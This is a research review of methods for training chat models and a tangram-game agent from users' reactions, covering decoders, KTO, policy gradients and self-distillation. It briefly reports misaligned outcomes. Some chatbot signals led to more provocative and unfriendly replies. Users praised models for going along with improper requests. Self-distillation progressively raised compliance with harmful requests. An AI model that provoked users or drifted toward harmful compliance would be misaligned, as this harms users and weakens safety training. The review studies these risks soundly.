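Chen and colleagues combined two kinds of labels with three training methods. One decoder labeled each action positive or negative, and the other could also label it neutral. Filtered fine-tuning used only the positives. The policy gradient also used the negatives, with a reward of −0.1 and the inverse propensity weight. KTO treated positives as desirable and negatives as undesirable. All three methods ignored actions with a neutral label.

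A reward of −0.1 penalizes a failure much less than the −1 used in the card game and CoGen. Failures also outnumbered successes by two or three to one in the early rounds, so Chen and colleagues sampled fewer of them, giving each training batch about five successes for every four failures. Under the policy gradient, the failures in a batch then had about 8 percent of the successes' total weight (4 × 0.1 against 5 × 1), before the inverse propensity weight.

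The first model learned from 90 successful turns in 25 games between people, plus a few synthetic turns in which the person asks for a picture to be deselected. People seldom have to correct each other this way, but they would often have to correct the model. All the pictures in the later games were new to this model.

### Results with live users

Over four weeks, 33 crowdworkers played 7,230 games containing 55,004 utterances. The variants ran at the same time, with players assigned at random, and each variant played about 330 games per round. The table shows the share of games each variant won after one, two and three rounds of training. The initial model won 31.4 percent of its games. Its click accuracy, the share of clicks that selected a target or deselected a non-target, was 59.7 percent.

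| Training method and labels | Games won, round 1 | Games won, round 2 | Games won, round 3 | Click accuracy, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, two-way | 55.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% | 69.9% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, three-way | 55.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| Policy gradient, two-way | 50.0% | 64.4% | 70.7% | 68.8% |
| Policy gradient, three-way | 56.8% | 62.4% | 70.3% | 67.0% |
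| KTO, two-way | 45.1% | 52.0% | 46.9% | 58.5% |
| KTO, three-way | 50.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 64.0% |

Only the leading variant, filtered fine-tuning with two-way labels, continued after the third round. Its success rate stayed at about 77 percent for two rounds and then reached 81.9 percent. By then it needed 6.7 turns per game, down from 8.9. Chen and colleagues suspected that the plateau came from training too few of the model's weights, but training more of them brought only a small improvement. Two people playing together won all 50 of their games and needed 4.6 turns on average.

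User adaptation explains very little of the gain. When Chen and colleagues redeployed the initial model in the last round, it won 33.0 percent of its games, compared with 31.4 percent at the start. Players' vocabulary did shrink in games with the leading variant, from 1,458 to 1,179 different words over the first three rounds, but this did not noticeably help the initial model.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than the overall improvement. Each figure comes from about 330 games, so a difference between two variants has a standard error of three to four points. With two-way labels, filtered fine-tuning led the policy gradient by 8.0 points in the third round, more than twice the standard error, but with three-way labels it led by 3.7 points, about one standard error. The two filtered fine-tuning variants differed by 4.7 points, although neither used any failures.

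With two-way labels, the 8.0-point lead in games won corresponds to a lead of only 1.1 points in click accuracy. A win requires several correct picks within ten turns, so a small difference per click can become a large one per game.

### How a KTO variant broke down

After two rounds of training, the model trained with KTO on two-way labels began to produce actions that the game could not carry out, such as "Deselect A select A B", which removes and adds the same picture, and "Deselect select select", which names no picture. Chen and colleagues had set KTO's learning rate and its constant β higher than in the original implementation and trained for more passes, because this had worked better in the pilot and the first round.

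Before the third round, the researchers stopped giving each success four times the weight of a failure, sampled fewer failures and blocked any output that did not have the form of a legal action. The invalid actions disappeared, but the share of games won fell further, from 52.0 to 46.9 percent. In that round, players used phrases such as "start over" and "deselect everything" 47 times with this model, compared with 7 times with the leading variant.

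Chen and colleagues suspect that KTO is harder to tune when a model is trained repeatedly. Penalising the whole action may also have contributed, because this penalises words such as "select" that every legal action needs. Enough penalties could move probability towards malformed actions, which hardly occur in the early logs and so have no rewards. The policy gradient penalises the same words but gives failures much less weight, which could explain why Chen and colleagues report no such breakdown for it.

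### A decoder that leans towards negative

The two-way decoder's prompt includes the instruction "Lean towards negative if it sounds neutral," but it also lists moving on to the next stage as a sign of positive feedback. These hints conflict when someone moves on without comment. In one game, the person asked for a house, the model selected F, and the person then wrote "horned roof". The decoder labelled this message negative, but Chen and colleagues explain that the person had accepted F and was describing the next target. Without the pictures, "horned roof" could easily be read as a second description of the house.

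To measure such errors, Chen and colleagues had people annotate about 1,000 turns per round from the leading variant's games. The annotators read the person's next message and judged whether the person was satisfied. They could also answer that the person was satisfied even though the model had missed a selection or made a wrong one. These answers presumably make up the neutral category in the results.

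More than 90 percent of the decoder's positive labels were correct in every round if neutral turns count as acceptable. If they don't, about 65 percent were correct in the initial model's games and 84 percent after three rounds. Chen and colleagues also report that false negatives made up roughly 15 percent of all the two-way decoder's predictions, so they made up a larger share of its negative labels. The next table, calculated from their published error rates, shows what the positive and negative labels contained.

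| Decoder and games | Negatives where the person was satisfied | Negatives where the turn was neutral | Positives where the person was dissatisfied | Positives where the turn was neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, initial model | 22% | 16% | 8% | 27% |
| Two-way, after three rounds | 24% | 6% | 3% | 13% |
| Three-way, initial model | 13% | 13% | 5% | 21% |
| Three-way, after three rounds | 13% | 6% | under 2% | 10% |

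In the initial model's games, the two-way decoder labelled nearly half of all satisfactory actions negative. These mislabelled actions made up 16 percent of all turns, while the satisfactory actions it labelled positive made up 17 percent. It rarely made the opposite mistake, labelling only about 4 percent of unsatisfactory actions positive.

The prompt therefore made the negative labels unreliable by design, since some good actions would be labeled negative. This is reasonable for filtered fine-tuning, where a false negative only removes a training example, while a false positive trains the model to repeat a mistake. But the policy gradient and KTO penalize a good action when it is labeled negative, so testing all three methods on the same labels gave positive-only training an advantage.

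It is less clear that this advantage decided the result. Chen and colleagues argue that the learner is robust to false negatives because negatives have less influence than positives, and the numbers for the policy gradient support this. Failures were sampled less often, so only about 28 percent of the initial model's negatives remained in training, and each had a tenth of the weight of a success. Rewards for satisfactory actions therefore outweighed mistaken penalties for those actions by about 38 to 1.

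The inverse propensity weight would reduce that ratio, because the weight on good actions grows as training makes them more likely. The initial model already chose a satisfactory action about a third of the time, so even perfect training could raise the average weight of such actions only about threefold. The rewards would still outweigh the mistaken penalties by about 12 to 1.

Failures had much more weight with KTO. A success counted four times as much as a failure in the first two rounds, but the initial model's failures were almost three times as common, so the failures together had about 70 percent of the successes' total weight. Any harm from mistaken penalties should therefore show up here. KTO with three-way labels, whose negatives were cleaner, beat KTO with two-way labels in every round, by 5, 10 and 19 points. With the policy gradient, neither kind of label was consistently better.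 This fits the idea that mistaken penalties matter once failures have substantial weight, although the breakdown of two-way KTO may have had another cause.

The three-way decoder also labelled many satisfactory actions neutral, which removed them from training. After three rounds, it labelled about 56 percent of satisfactory actions positive, compared with 68 percent for the two-way decoder. Chen and colleagues conclude that more data works better, even if it is slightly noisy. Their evidence is weak, because filtered fine-tuning with three-way labels was slightly ahead for two rounds and fell behind only in the third.

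### Does the number of possible actions explain the result?

Chen and colleagues expected successes to be more informative than failures because their model chooses from a large set of actions. In one turn, the model can change the state of any group of the ten pictures, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible actions. If each action were equally likely to be the right one, a failure would carry 0.0014 bits of information and a success would carry 10 bits.

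In practice the model usually has far fewer sensible options. People tend to describe one target at a time, and after "no, that is a bird" the model mainly has to choose among the other pictures. A failure then carries roughly 0.15 bits of information, less than for the follower in the card game, which benefited from failures. But the number of options cannot be the whole explanation, because the model that wrote instructions in that game could choose among countless sentences, and it also did slightly worse without its failures.

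The argument also explains why failures might not help, but not why they would do harm. Chen and colleagues say that negative feedback seemed to confuse the learner. Any harm would have to come from something else, such as wrong labels, penalties that shift probability to other wrong actions, or a smaller share of successes in each batch.

Penalties may also be less necessary in this game because a person whose description fails usually tries again, so a success often follows a failure in the same conversation. The model took three attempts to find the letter S, and the approved switch to G entered the training data with the original description still in its context. Filtered fine-tuning could therefore teach the model which picture the person meant without penalising the two wrong ones. However, the model learned this as a correction after two rejections, which is not quite the same as learning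 to pick G straight away.

### Separating failures from other changes

Comparing filtered fine-tuning with KTO reveals little about the effect of training on failures, because the two methods differed in too many other ways. KTO used a different optimiser, a learning rate that was ten times lower and stayed constant instead of falling during training, and ten times as much weight on a term that encourages varied output. It also applies a different objective to successes. KTO might therefore have done badly even if every failure had been labelled correctly.

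The policy gradient is a much closer match to filtered fine-tuning. It shared all of these settings and makes the same update for a success. But each training batch contained 64 examples, which were all successes under filtered fine-tuning and only about 36 successes under the policy gradient. The updates from successes were therefore noisier with the policy gradient, even if training on failures did no harm. Chen and colleagues also describe label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming too certain of its training answers, as part of the supervised method, so the treatment of successes may have differed there too.

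From the second round on, the variants also trained on different games. A model that wins more often receives more approvals, so it has more successes to learn from in the next round. An early lead, even one due to chance, can grow this way.

The first round of training comes closest to isolating the effect of failures, because every variant learned from the same games with the initial model. In that round, filtered fine-tuning led the policy gradient by 5.1 points with two-way labels and trailed it by 1.0 with three-way labels. The average lead was about 2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance. It grew to about 4 points in the second round and 6 in the third. Training on failures may have become more harmful, or the leading models may have collected better data.

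The evidence against training on failures is therefore weaker than it appears from the final ranking. In the fairest comparison, adding failures at a tenth of the weight of successes made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues did not deploy a policy gradient with the stronger penalties used in the card game, so we don't know whether those would have helped or done more damage.

The comparison may also have ended too early to show a benefit from training on failures, since the four tangram variants that did so stopped after the third round. In Suhr and Artzi's card game, the follower trained without negatives kept up until about the third round and fell behind only afterwards. In the leading tangram variant's games, the actions people rejected became more similar to the ones a human listener would have chosen, and a model can learn more from such near misses than from random errors.

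## Chat assistants: complaints in conversation logs as labels

In the tangram games, researchers knew which pictures the person had in mind, so they could compare a reaction with the right answer. A conversation with a chat assistant has no recorded target. If someone asks for a pasta recipe, many answers would do, and the person may only find out what they want by reading the first one. Often the only evidence of whether the answer was good is the user's next message. The goal can also change, as when someone receives a good recipe and then asks for a vegan one.

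### Early proxies for satisfaction

One early approach labelled answers by how users behaved rather than by what they said about the answers. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used logs from BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, with 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and as many from its users. They labelled each chatbot message by whether the user replied at all, whether the reply had at least 5 or 20 words, and whether its tone was positive or joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Its weights stayed the same, but the selected replies show what training on each signal would encourage.

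Crowdworkers compared the new replies with the original chatbot's in 200 conversations. Selecting for long user replies (20 words or more) won 12 percentage points more comparisons than it lost, and selecting for joy won 9.5 points more than it lost. Selecting for any user reply lost slightly more often than it won.

Some of the signals also encouraged bad behaviour. A language model rated 17 percent of the original replies as controversial, compared with 24.5 percent under the "any reply" signal and 8.5 percent under the joy signal. Unfriendly replies rose from 9 to 12.5 percent under both the "any reply" and "20 words" signals. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked people into answering. With 200 replies per version, the rise in controversial replies is just under two standard errors and the rise in unfriendly ones is about one, so the evidence is stronger for the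 drop under the joy signal.

These labels fail because the same behaviour can have opposite causes. People leave a conversation when they are annoyed, but also when they have what they came for, and a long reply may show interest or be a tirade. Researchers are still looking for better proxies. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read a model's answers. Adding these signals to a model that predicts users' preferences raised its accuracy from 55 to 64 percent, but more than a third of its predictions were still wrong.

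### What people write after a bad answer

The alternative is to read what users write. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' reactions into four negative kinds and one positive. They took the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models, kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive, and found 101 reactions in them. The last column of the table adds reasons the answer may not have been at fault.

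| Reaction | Example | Cases | Why the answer may have been fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | The first request was unclear |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | The user wants more detail or reassurance |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 | The correction adds a new condition |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 | The user is mistaken |
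| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 | |

Users say outright that the model made an error in only 31 of the 92 negative reactions. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the whole collection, it extracted about 174,000 reactions, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one. They do not find this imbalance surprising, since correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has less practical use.

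Many follow-ups that look like complaints are new requests. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked, received an explanation, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The extraction model labelled this a request for clarification, as if the explanation had left something out, but the human annotator considered it a new question.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a test for telling faults from new wishes. They split a user's follow-up into separate points and ask whether every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy each one. If so, as with a corrected fact, the point identifies a fault. If a valid answer could leave it out, as with a request to explain something through a kitchen analogy, the point is an extra wish. The remaining points give no usable direction because they are vague, contradict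 the request or ask for something else.

They had a language model apply this test to 15,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 19 percent of the points were faults, 43 percent extra wishes and 38 percent unusable. The exact shares depend on the model's judgement, and they instructed it to choose the last category when in doubt. Even so, a developer who penalised every answer that drew such a follow-up would often penalise it for lacking something nobody had asked for.

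### How reliably a model can find complaints

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) is the most thorough test of these reactions as training data. It compares LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) with WildChat because people used the two services differently. Most LMSYS users were testing and comparing models, and many of their tasks are odd or badly defined. WildChat users received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs and mostly brought everyday work, so their conversations are longer and their instructions more complex.

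Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, using the same five kinds of reaction. Two annotators mostly agreed on whether a message gave positive, negative or no feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less when they also had to name the kind of negative reaction, with a kappa of 0.60.

They then gave GPT-4o-mini the whole conversation and some worked examples, and asked it to label each message. This is harder than decoding feedback in the tangram game, where the person was known to be guiding the model to a set of pictures. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found 58 percent of the messages that annotators had marked as negative feedback, but only about 30 percent of the messages it marked as negative were negative according to the annotators. The published figures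 are not entirely consistent, since those for the two-way test (feedback or none) imply that two thirds of the messages contained feedback, while those for the three-way test imply about a quarter. GPT-4o-mini made many errors in both tests.

At 30 percent precision, seven in ten penalties would fall on answers the user had not complained about. The two-way decoder in the tangram games was considerably more precise. Much of the ambiguity of a −1 in chat therefore comes from uncertainty about whether the user complained at all, even before considering whether the complaint was fair.

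### Which requests lead to complaints

If people complain mainly about bad answers, the requests that lead to complaints should look like any others. To check this, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 requests from each collection that had led to negative feedback, 1,000 that had led to positive feedback and 1,000 at random. They first ruled out the model's refusals to help as the explanation for complaints. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of answers in every group and were no more common before complaints.

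They also scored the requests from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including how specific and how complex they were. In LMSYS, random requests averaged 0.31 and requests that led to complaints averaged 0.23. For specificity alone, the scores were 0.31 and 0.22. In WildChat, the averages were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.32.

The quality of the first request therefore affects what a model can learn from a complaint. When someone types a vague request to see what a model will do, the model has to guess what they mean, and a complaint may only mean that it guessed wrong, as with the player who asks for "the bird" when two pictures look like birds. This is less of a problem for WildChat complaints because they follow requests of ordinary quality. The scores measure clarity imperfectly, though, because most of the criteria favor demanding requests, and a simple question can also be clear.

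Requests that led to praise had the lowest average score in LMSYS, 0.18, and were slightly more toxic than the others in both collections. Liu and colleagues read these requests and found that users often praised a model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many users praised the model to encourage it while trying to get around its safety training. Discarding the complaints would leave this praise in the training data.

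### Training on the complaints

Liu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, in four ways. The first used KTO, with praised answers marked desirable and answers that drew complaints marked undesirable. The other three used ordinary supervised training on about 20,000 new answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini answered random requests for one method, requests that had led to complaints for another, and those same requests for the third, where it also saw the complaints.

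They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and on 500 WildBench questions, which come from real users and are over five times as long on average. GPT-4 scored the answers, using a different scale for each test.

| Source and training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
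| LMSYS, logged answers with KTO | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS, new answers, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, new answers, requests with complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, new answers that use the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, logged answers with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat, new answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
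| WildChat, new answers, requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, new answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Only the KTO rows use complaints as penalties. Mistral improved considerably with the WildChat data, but Vicuna barely improved on the short questions and did worse on the long ones. Imitating GPT-4o-mini on random requests did better in every column, although that mainly reflects the stronger teacher. Liu and colleagues did not train a model on the praised answers alone, so their results do not show whether the penalties helped or hurt.

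Complaints also did not reliably show which requests needed better answers. Choosing requests that had led to complaints helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but made Mistral worse, and helped neither model on WildBench. One reason may be that the complaints were about older models, mostly Vicuna-13B in LMSYS and 2023 versions of GPT in WildChat, whose weaknesses may differ from those of the models being trained.

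Using the content of the complaint raised three of the four MT-Bench scores compared with answering the same requests without it. On WildBench, it lowered all four scores, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to meet wishes that users mentioned only later may follow such instructions less closely.

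Their comparison of individual answers supports this explanation. A reward model (a model that scores answers) compared answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without access to the complaint. When given only the original LMSYS request, the reward model scored the answer that used the complaint higher in 19 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent when it was also given the complaint. For WildChat, the figures were 9 and 44 percent. If most complaints had pointed out faults in answering the original request, fixing those faults should have raised scores in both tests. Meeting an additional wish raises the score only if the reward model is also given that wish.

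A 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues came closer to testing positive-only training. They fine-tuned Mistral on about 8,400 praised answers and had three automatic judges compare its responses with those of the original model. The fine-tuned model won 70, 72 and 78 percent of comparisons, depending on the judge. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen chats gave 64, 68 and 75 percent, so most of the gain came from imitating chat models in general rather than from users' praise. They then continued training with KTO, adding answers that users had called wrong, and the figures rose to 74, 75 and 79 percent.

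This result slightly favours using failures, but it may partly reflect the additional training, because they did not continue training another copy on praised answers alone for comparison. They also used only the two kinds of reaction in which the user points out an error, leaving out rephrasings and requests for clarification. Liu and colleagues used every kind of negative feedback, which may explain why KTO worked less well for them.

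### When a model judge disagrees with the user

A developer could try to filter out unfair complaints by asking a strong model whether each one is justified. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give reasons to be careful with this filter in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They also argue that earlier studies, including one by Liu and colleagues, underrated complaints by relying on model judges.

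They began with 500 hard questions, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic, and good answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model made four faulty versions of each answer, each with a single error of a different kind, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition. They wrote a short complaint for each version explaining how to fix the error. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers with and without the complaint. The large model fixed 86.3 percent of the errors without the complaint and 95.6 percent with it. The small model fixed 49.2 percent without it and 80.8 percent with it.

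They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after removing those that reflected only one person's taste or circumstances. A model classed 47.9 percent of complaints as relevant to anyone asking the same question. With those complaints, the large model's success rate rose from 70 to 89 percent and the small model's from 26 to 53 percent.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged which revision was better without seeing the complaint. For the real conversations, it chose the revision the large model wrote without the complaint in 55.4 percent of cases and the one written with it in 32.5 percent. To check whether the judge was wrong, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where the model fixed the problem only when it had the complaint. In the real conversations, the judge chose the fixed answer in 34 percent of those cases for the large model and 54 percent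 for the small one. For the artificial errors, it did so in 54.6 percent for the large model and 80.8 percent for the small one.

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that had these artificial errors added, it chose the original at least 96 percent of the time. It was less reliable when the two answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes of tone and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that these changes influenced its choices.

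They also found that the large model judged the small model's revisions less accurately when it would have needed a complaint to fix the error itself. It picked the fixed answer 87.7 percent of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2 percent for errors it could fix only with a complaint. A filter based on such a model would probably discard some of the complaints the model could learn most from. A judge's disagreement is therefore weak grounds for deleting a complaint that names a specific fault.

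The study does not show that most overruled complaints are right. Every complaint about an artificial error was true by design, so that experiment had no mistaken users for a judge to overrule. For real conversations, "fixed" meant that a model rated the revision as addressing the complaint, so a revision that gave in to a mistaken user would also count. These ratings agreed poorly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the artificial errors).

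The study also does not show that an overruled complaint should become a reward of −1. The largest gains came from complaints that explained the fix. A bare "wrong" raised the success rate by only about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one, and the model could reread its answer to look for the error, which it cannot do when it is penalized during training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they did not train any models.

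Their criticism weakens part of the argument that logs are too noisy. Bias could explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model gave low scores to answers that used the complaint, and GPT-4 may have shared that bias when scoring WildBench. But GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, where training on such answers usually helped. A general bias against them would have lowered scores on both benchmarks, so the failure on WildBench's long questions probably has another cause as well.

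Other studies have successfully trained models on users' reactions in real conversations. Jin and colleagues report gains on reasoning and other tasks. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models with four and eight billion parameters that learned from users' reactions, without annotators' comparisons, and matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters. A reward model may tolerate noise better than a policy that is penalized for each complaint, because it learns from many users how satisfied people tend to be with a kind of answer. One mistaken complaint has little effect if other users reacted differently. The reward model would still learn mistakes that many users share, such as praising a model for going along with an improper request.

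## Chat assistants: learning from what the complaint says

Developers who discard or penalise a failed answer ignore what the user wrote about it. But a complaint often describes the answer the user wanted, and a chat model can usually produce that answer once the complaint is in the conversation. This does not help the next user, because the model's weights stay the same. Several recent methods therefore use the complaint to find a better answer, then train the model to give that answer without the complaint.

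### Scoring an answer again with the complaint in view

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Only the words after "YES" are wrong, but a reward of −1 would make the whole sentence less probable, including "YES".

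Their method calculates the probability of each token in the answer twice. The first calculation uses the conversation up to the question. The second adds the complaint to the prompt, described as a future user message that should guide the answer. The model writes nothing new in either case, since it only assigns probabilities to tokens that are already there. The training signal for token *a*ᵢ is

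Aᵢ = log[P(*a*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *a*₁…*a*ᵢ₋₁; θ) / P(*a*ᵢ | *x*, *a*₁…*a*ᵢ₋₁; θ)],

where *x* is the conversation and *o* is the user's next message. This log-ratio is negative if the complaint makes the token less probable and positive if it makes it more probable. It takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient, so each token has its own reward.

The table gives an invented example for the token after "YES". The last two columns show how one update with a step size of 1 changes the logits. The self-distillation column shows the average update over the three options, and the last column shows the update from an ordinary penalty on the comma.

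| Next token | Probability without complaint | Probability with complaint | Log-ratio | Logit change, self-distillation | Logit change, −1 for the comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.80 | 0.04 | −3.00 | −0.48 | −0.20 |
| Full stop | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.92 | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| End of answer | 0.05 | 0.90 | +2.89 | +0.26 | +0.05 |

The ordinary penalty mostly raises the probability of the full stop, because that was the second most likely option. Self-distillation gives the largest increase to ending the answer, even though this was initially the least likely option. The full stop also gains probability at first because its log-ratio is above the average of −2.39, but it loses probability in later updates as the comma becomes rare.

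The average update is also the gradient of a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, with the second set held fixed. Researchers call this self-distillation, because the model learns to match the probabilities it would assign if it had more information. Unlike the loss on a plain penalty, this loss has a lower limit, because the divergence cannot fall below 0, the value it reaches when the complaint no longer changes the probabilities.

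*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method. The model writes a second attempt after a critique, and training makes its first attempt more like the second.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on WildFeedback, a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They used 14,000 conversations with a follow-up, which contained about 50,000 answers paired with the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written these answers, so in this experiment the four models rescored text they had not written.

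The table shows scores before and after training. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares answers with reference answers and corrects for length. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Arena-Hard has hard prompts, mostly in mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
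|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, DPO version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the changes are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so even the largest gain there amounts to about seven prompts. Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval is much clearer. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.4 points and its score on the hard Arena-Hard prompts fell by 0.6.

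As a check, they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9 and its IFEval score to 73.2, so the gains did not come from copying GPT's answers. The result provides little evidence about positive-only training, because the imitated answers included those that users had rejected. Users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the WildFeedback conversations. The comparison also included neither a model trained only on approved answers nor one trained with a penalty for rejected answers.

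### Irrelevant and hostile follow-ups

Self-distillation does not need a decoder to decide whether a message is a complaint, a step that was a major source of errors in the chat logs. In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the model drafts an email and the user then asks, "What is 27*4?" A decoder could mistake the change of subject for dissatisfaction. With self-distillation, the question hardly changes the probability of any word in the email, so the log-ratios are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. The researchers' other examples of unrelated follow-ups gave the same result, apart from some weak positive log-ratios on words the model had been unsure about.

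Such small effects may still add up if training repeats them. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models on 20 harmful requests that the models had previously refused or answered safely. The second calculation used a harmless remark, such as "I like Owls", in place of a complaint. After Qwen3 14B trained on its own answers with that remark, its compliance with the requests in a separate safety test rose from 31 percent to 73 percent. When simulated users praised the refusals, compliance also rose, to as much as 55 percent.

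These are peak values, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the point in training with the highest scores. Randomly generated harmless requests alone did not have this effect, but it still appeared when they were mixed with the harmful ones. A real log also mixes the two, so a developer should test for this effect even if individual irrelevant remarks seem to do nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test users who try to mislead the model. They acknowledge that their method cannot by itself tell benign from adversarial feedback, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the complaint. In their experiments with simulated users, the model changed quickly. One simulated user preferred short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge model preferred the trained model to the original in more than 85 percent of comparisons, and after 200 in more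 than 95 percent. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Such quick adaptation is useful for personalisation, but a hostile user of a shared model might be able to exploit it.

### Separate updates for faults and wishes

In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks the model to rewrite an email in a formal tone. Words such as "Hey" and "Quick" receive strongly negative log-ratios, so the model learns to write more formal work emails in general. If the original request did not call for a formal tone, the first draft was not wrong, and the next user may prefer a casual email.

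Li and colleagues try to prevent this by separating faults (Fix), extra wishes (Spec) and unusable remarks (Null). For example, a user might correct a fact, ask for a kitchen analogy and request an unrelated poem in the same message.

The corrected fact counts as a fault, so self-distillation uses it to change the model's default behaviour. The second calculation adds only the faults to the prompt and leaves out the rest of the message. An additional term keeps the model's probabilities close to those it assigned before training.

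The user's wish for a kitchen analogy trains a second component instead. This component reads a request and the model's answer, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. It learns from users' wishes during training, but in use it has only the request and the answer. If it suggests a change, the main model revises its answer once. The request for a poem produces no update.

The next table gives results for two models trained on the same 15,000 WildChat follow-ups as before. The values are averages over five runs.

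| Version | Qwen3-8B, IFEval | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | Ministral3-14B, IFEval | Ministral3-14B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Full method | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Wishes discarded | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Faults and wishes both change the default | 82.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Second component never learns to leave answers alone | 72.2 | 46.4 | 57.6 | 64.1 |
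| Self-distillation on the whole message | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |

Treating wishes as faults removed nearly all of Qwen's gain, and Qwen did better when the wishes were left out of training. Ministral did about equally well either way. The wishes still contained useful information, since the full method did best in every column, but a model benefited from them only if it also learned from examples where they did not apply. Without those examples, IFEval scores fell well below those of the untrained models, probably because the second component changed answers that already met the instructions.

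The last row shows Li and colleagues' rerun of the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed. The rerun made both models worse, although the method had improved Qwen3-8B in the original experiments. Li and colleagues selected different conversations, trained a small set of added weights, and may have tuned the rival method less carefully than their own. The conflict between the two results remains unresolved. The rerun also lacked the term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so we can't tell from its poor result how much harm the unusable remarks did.

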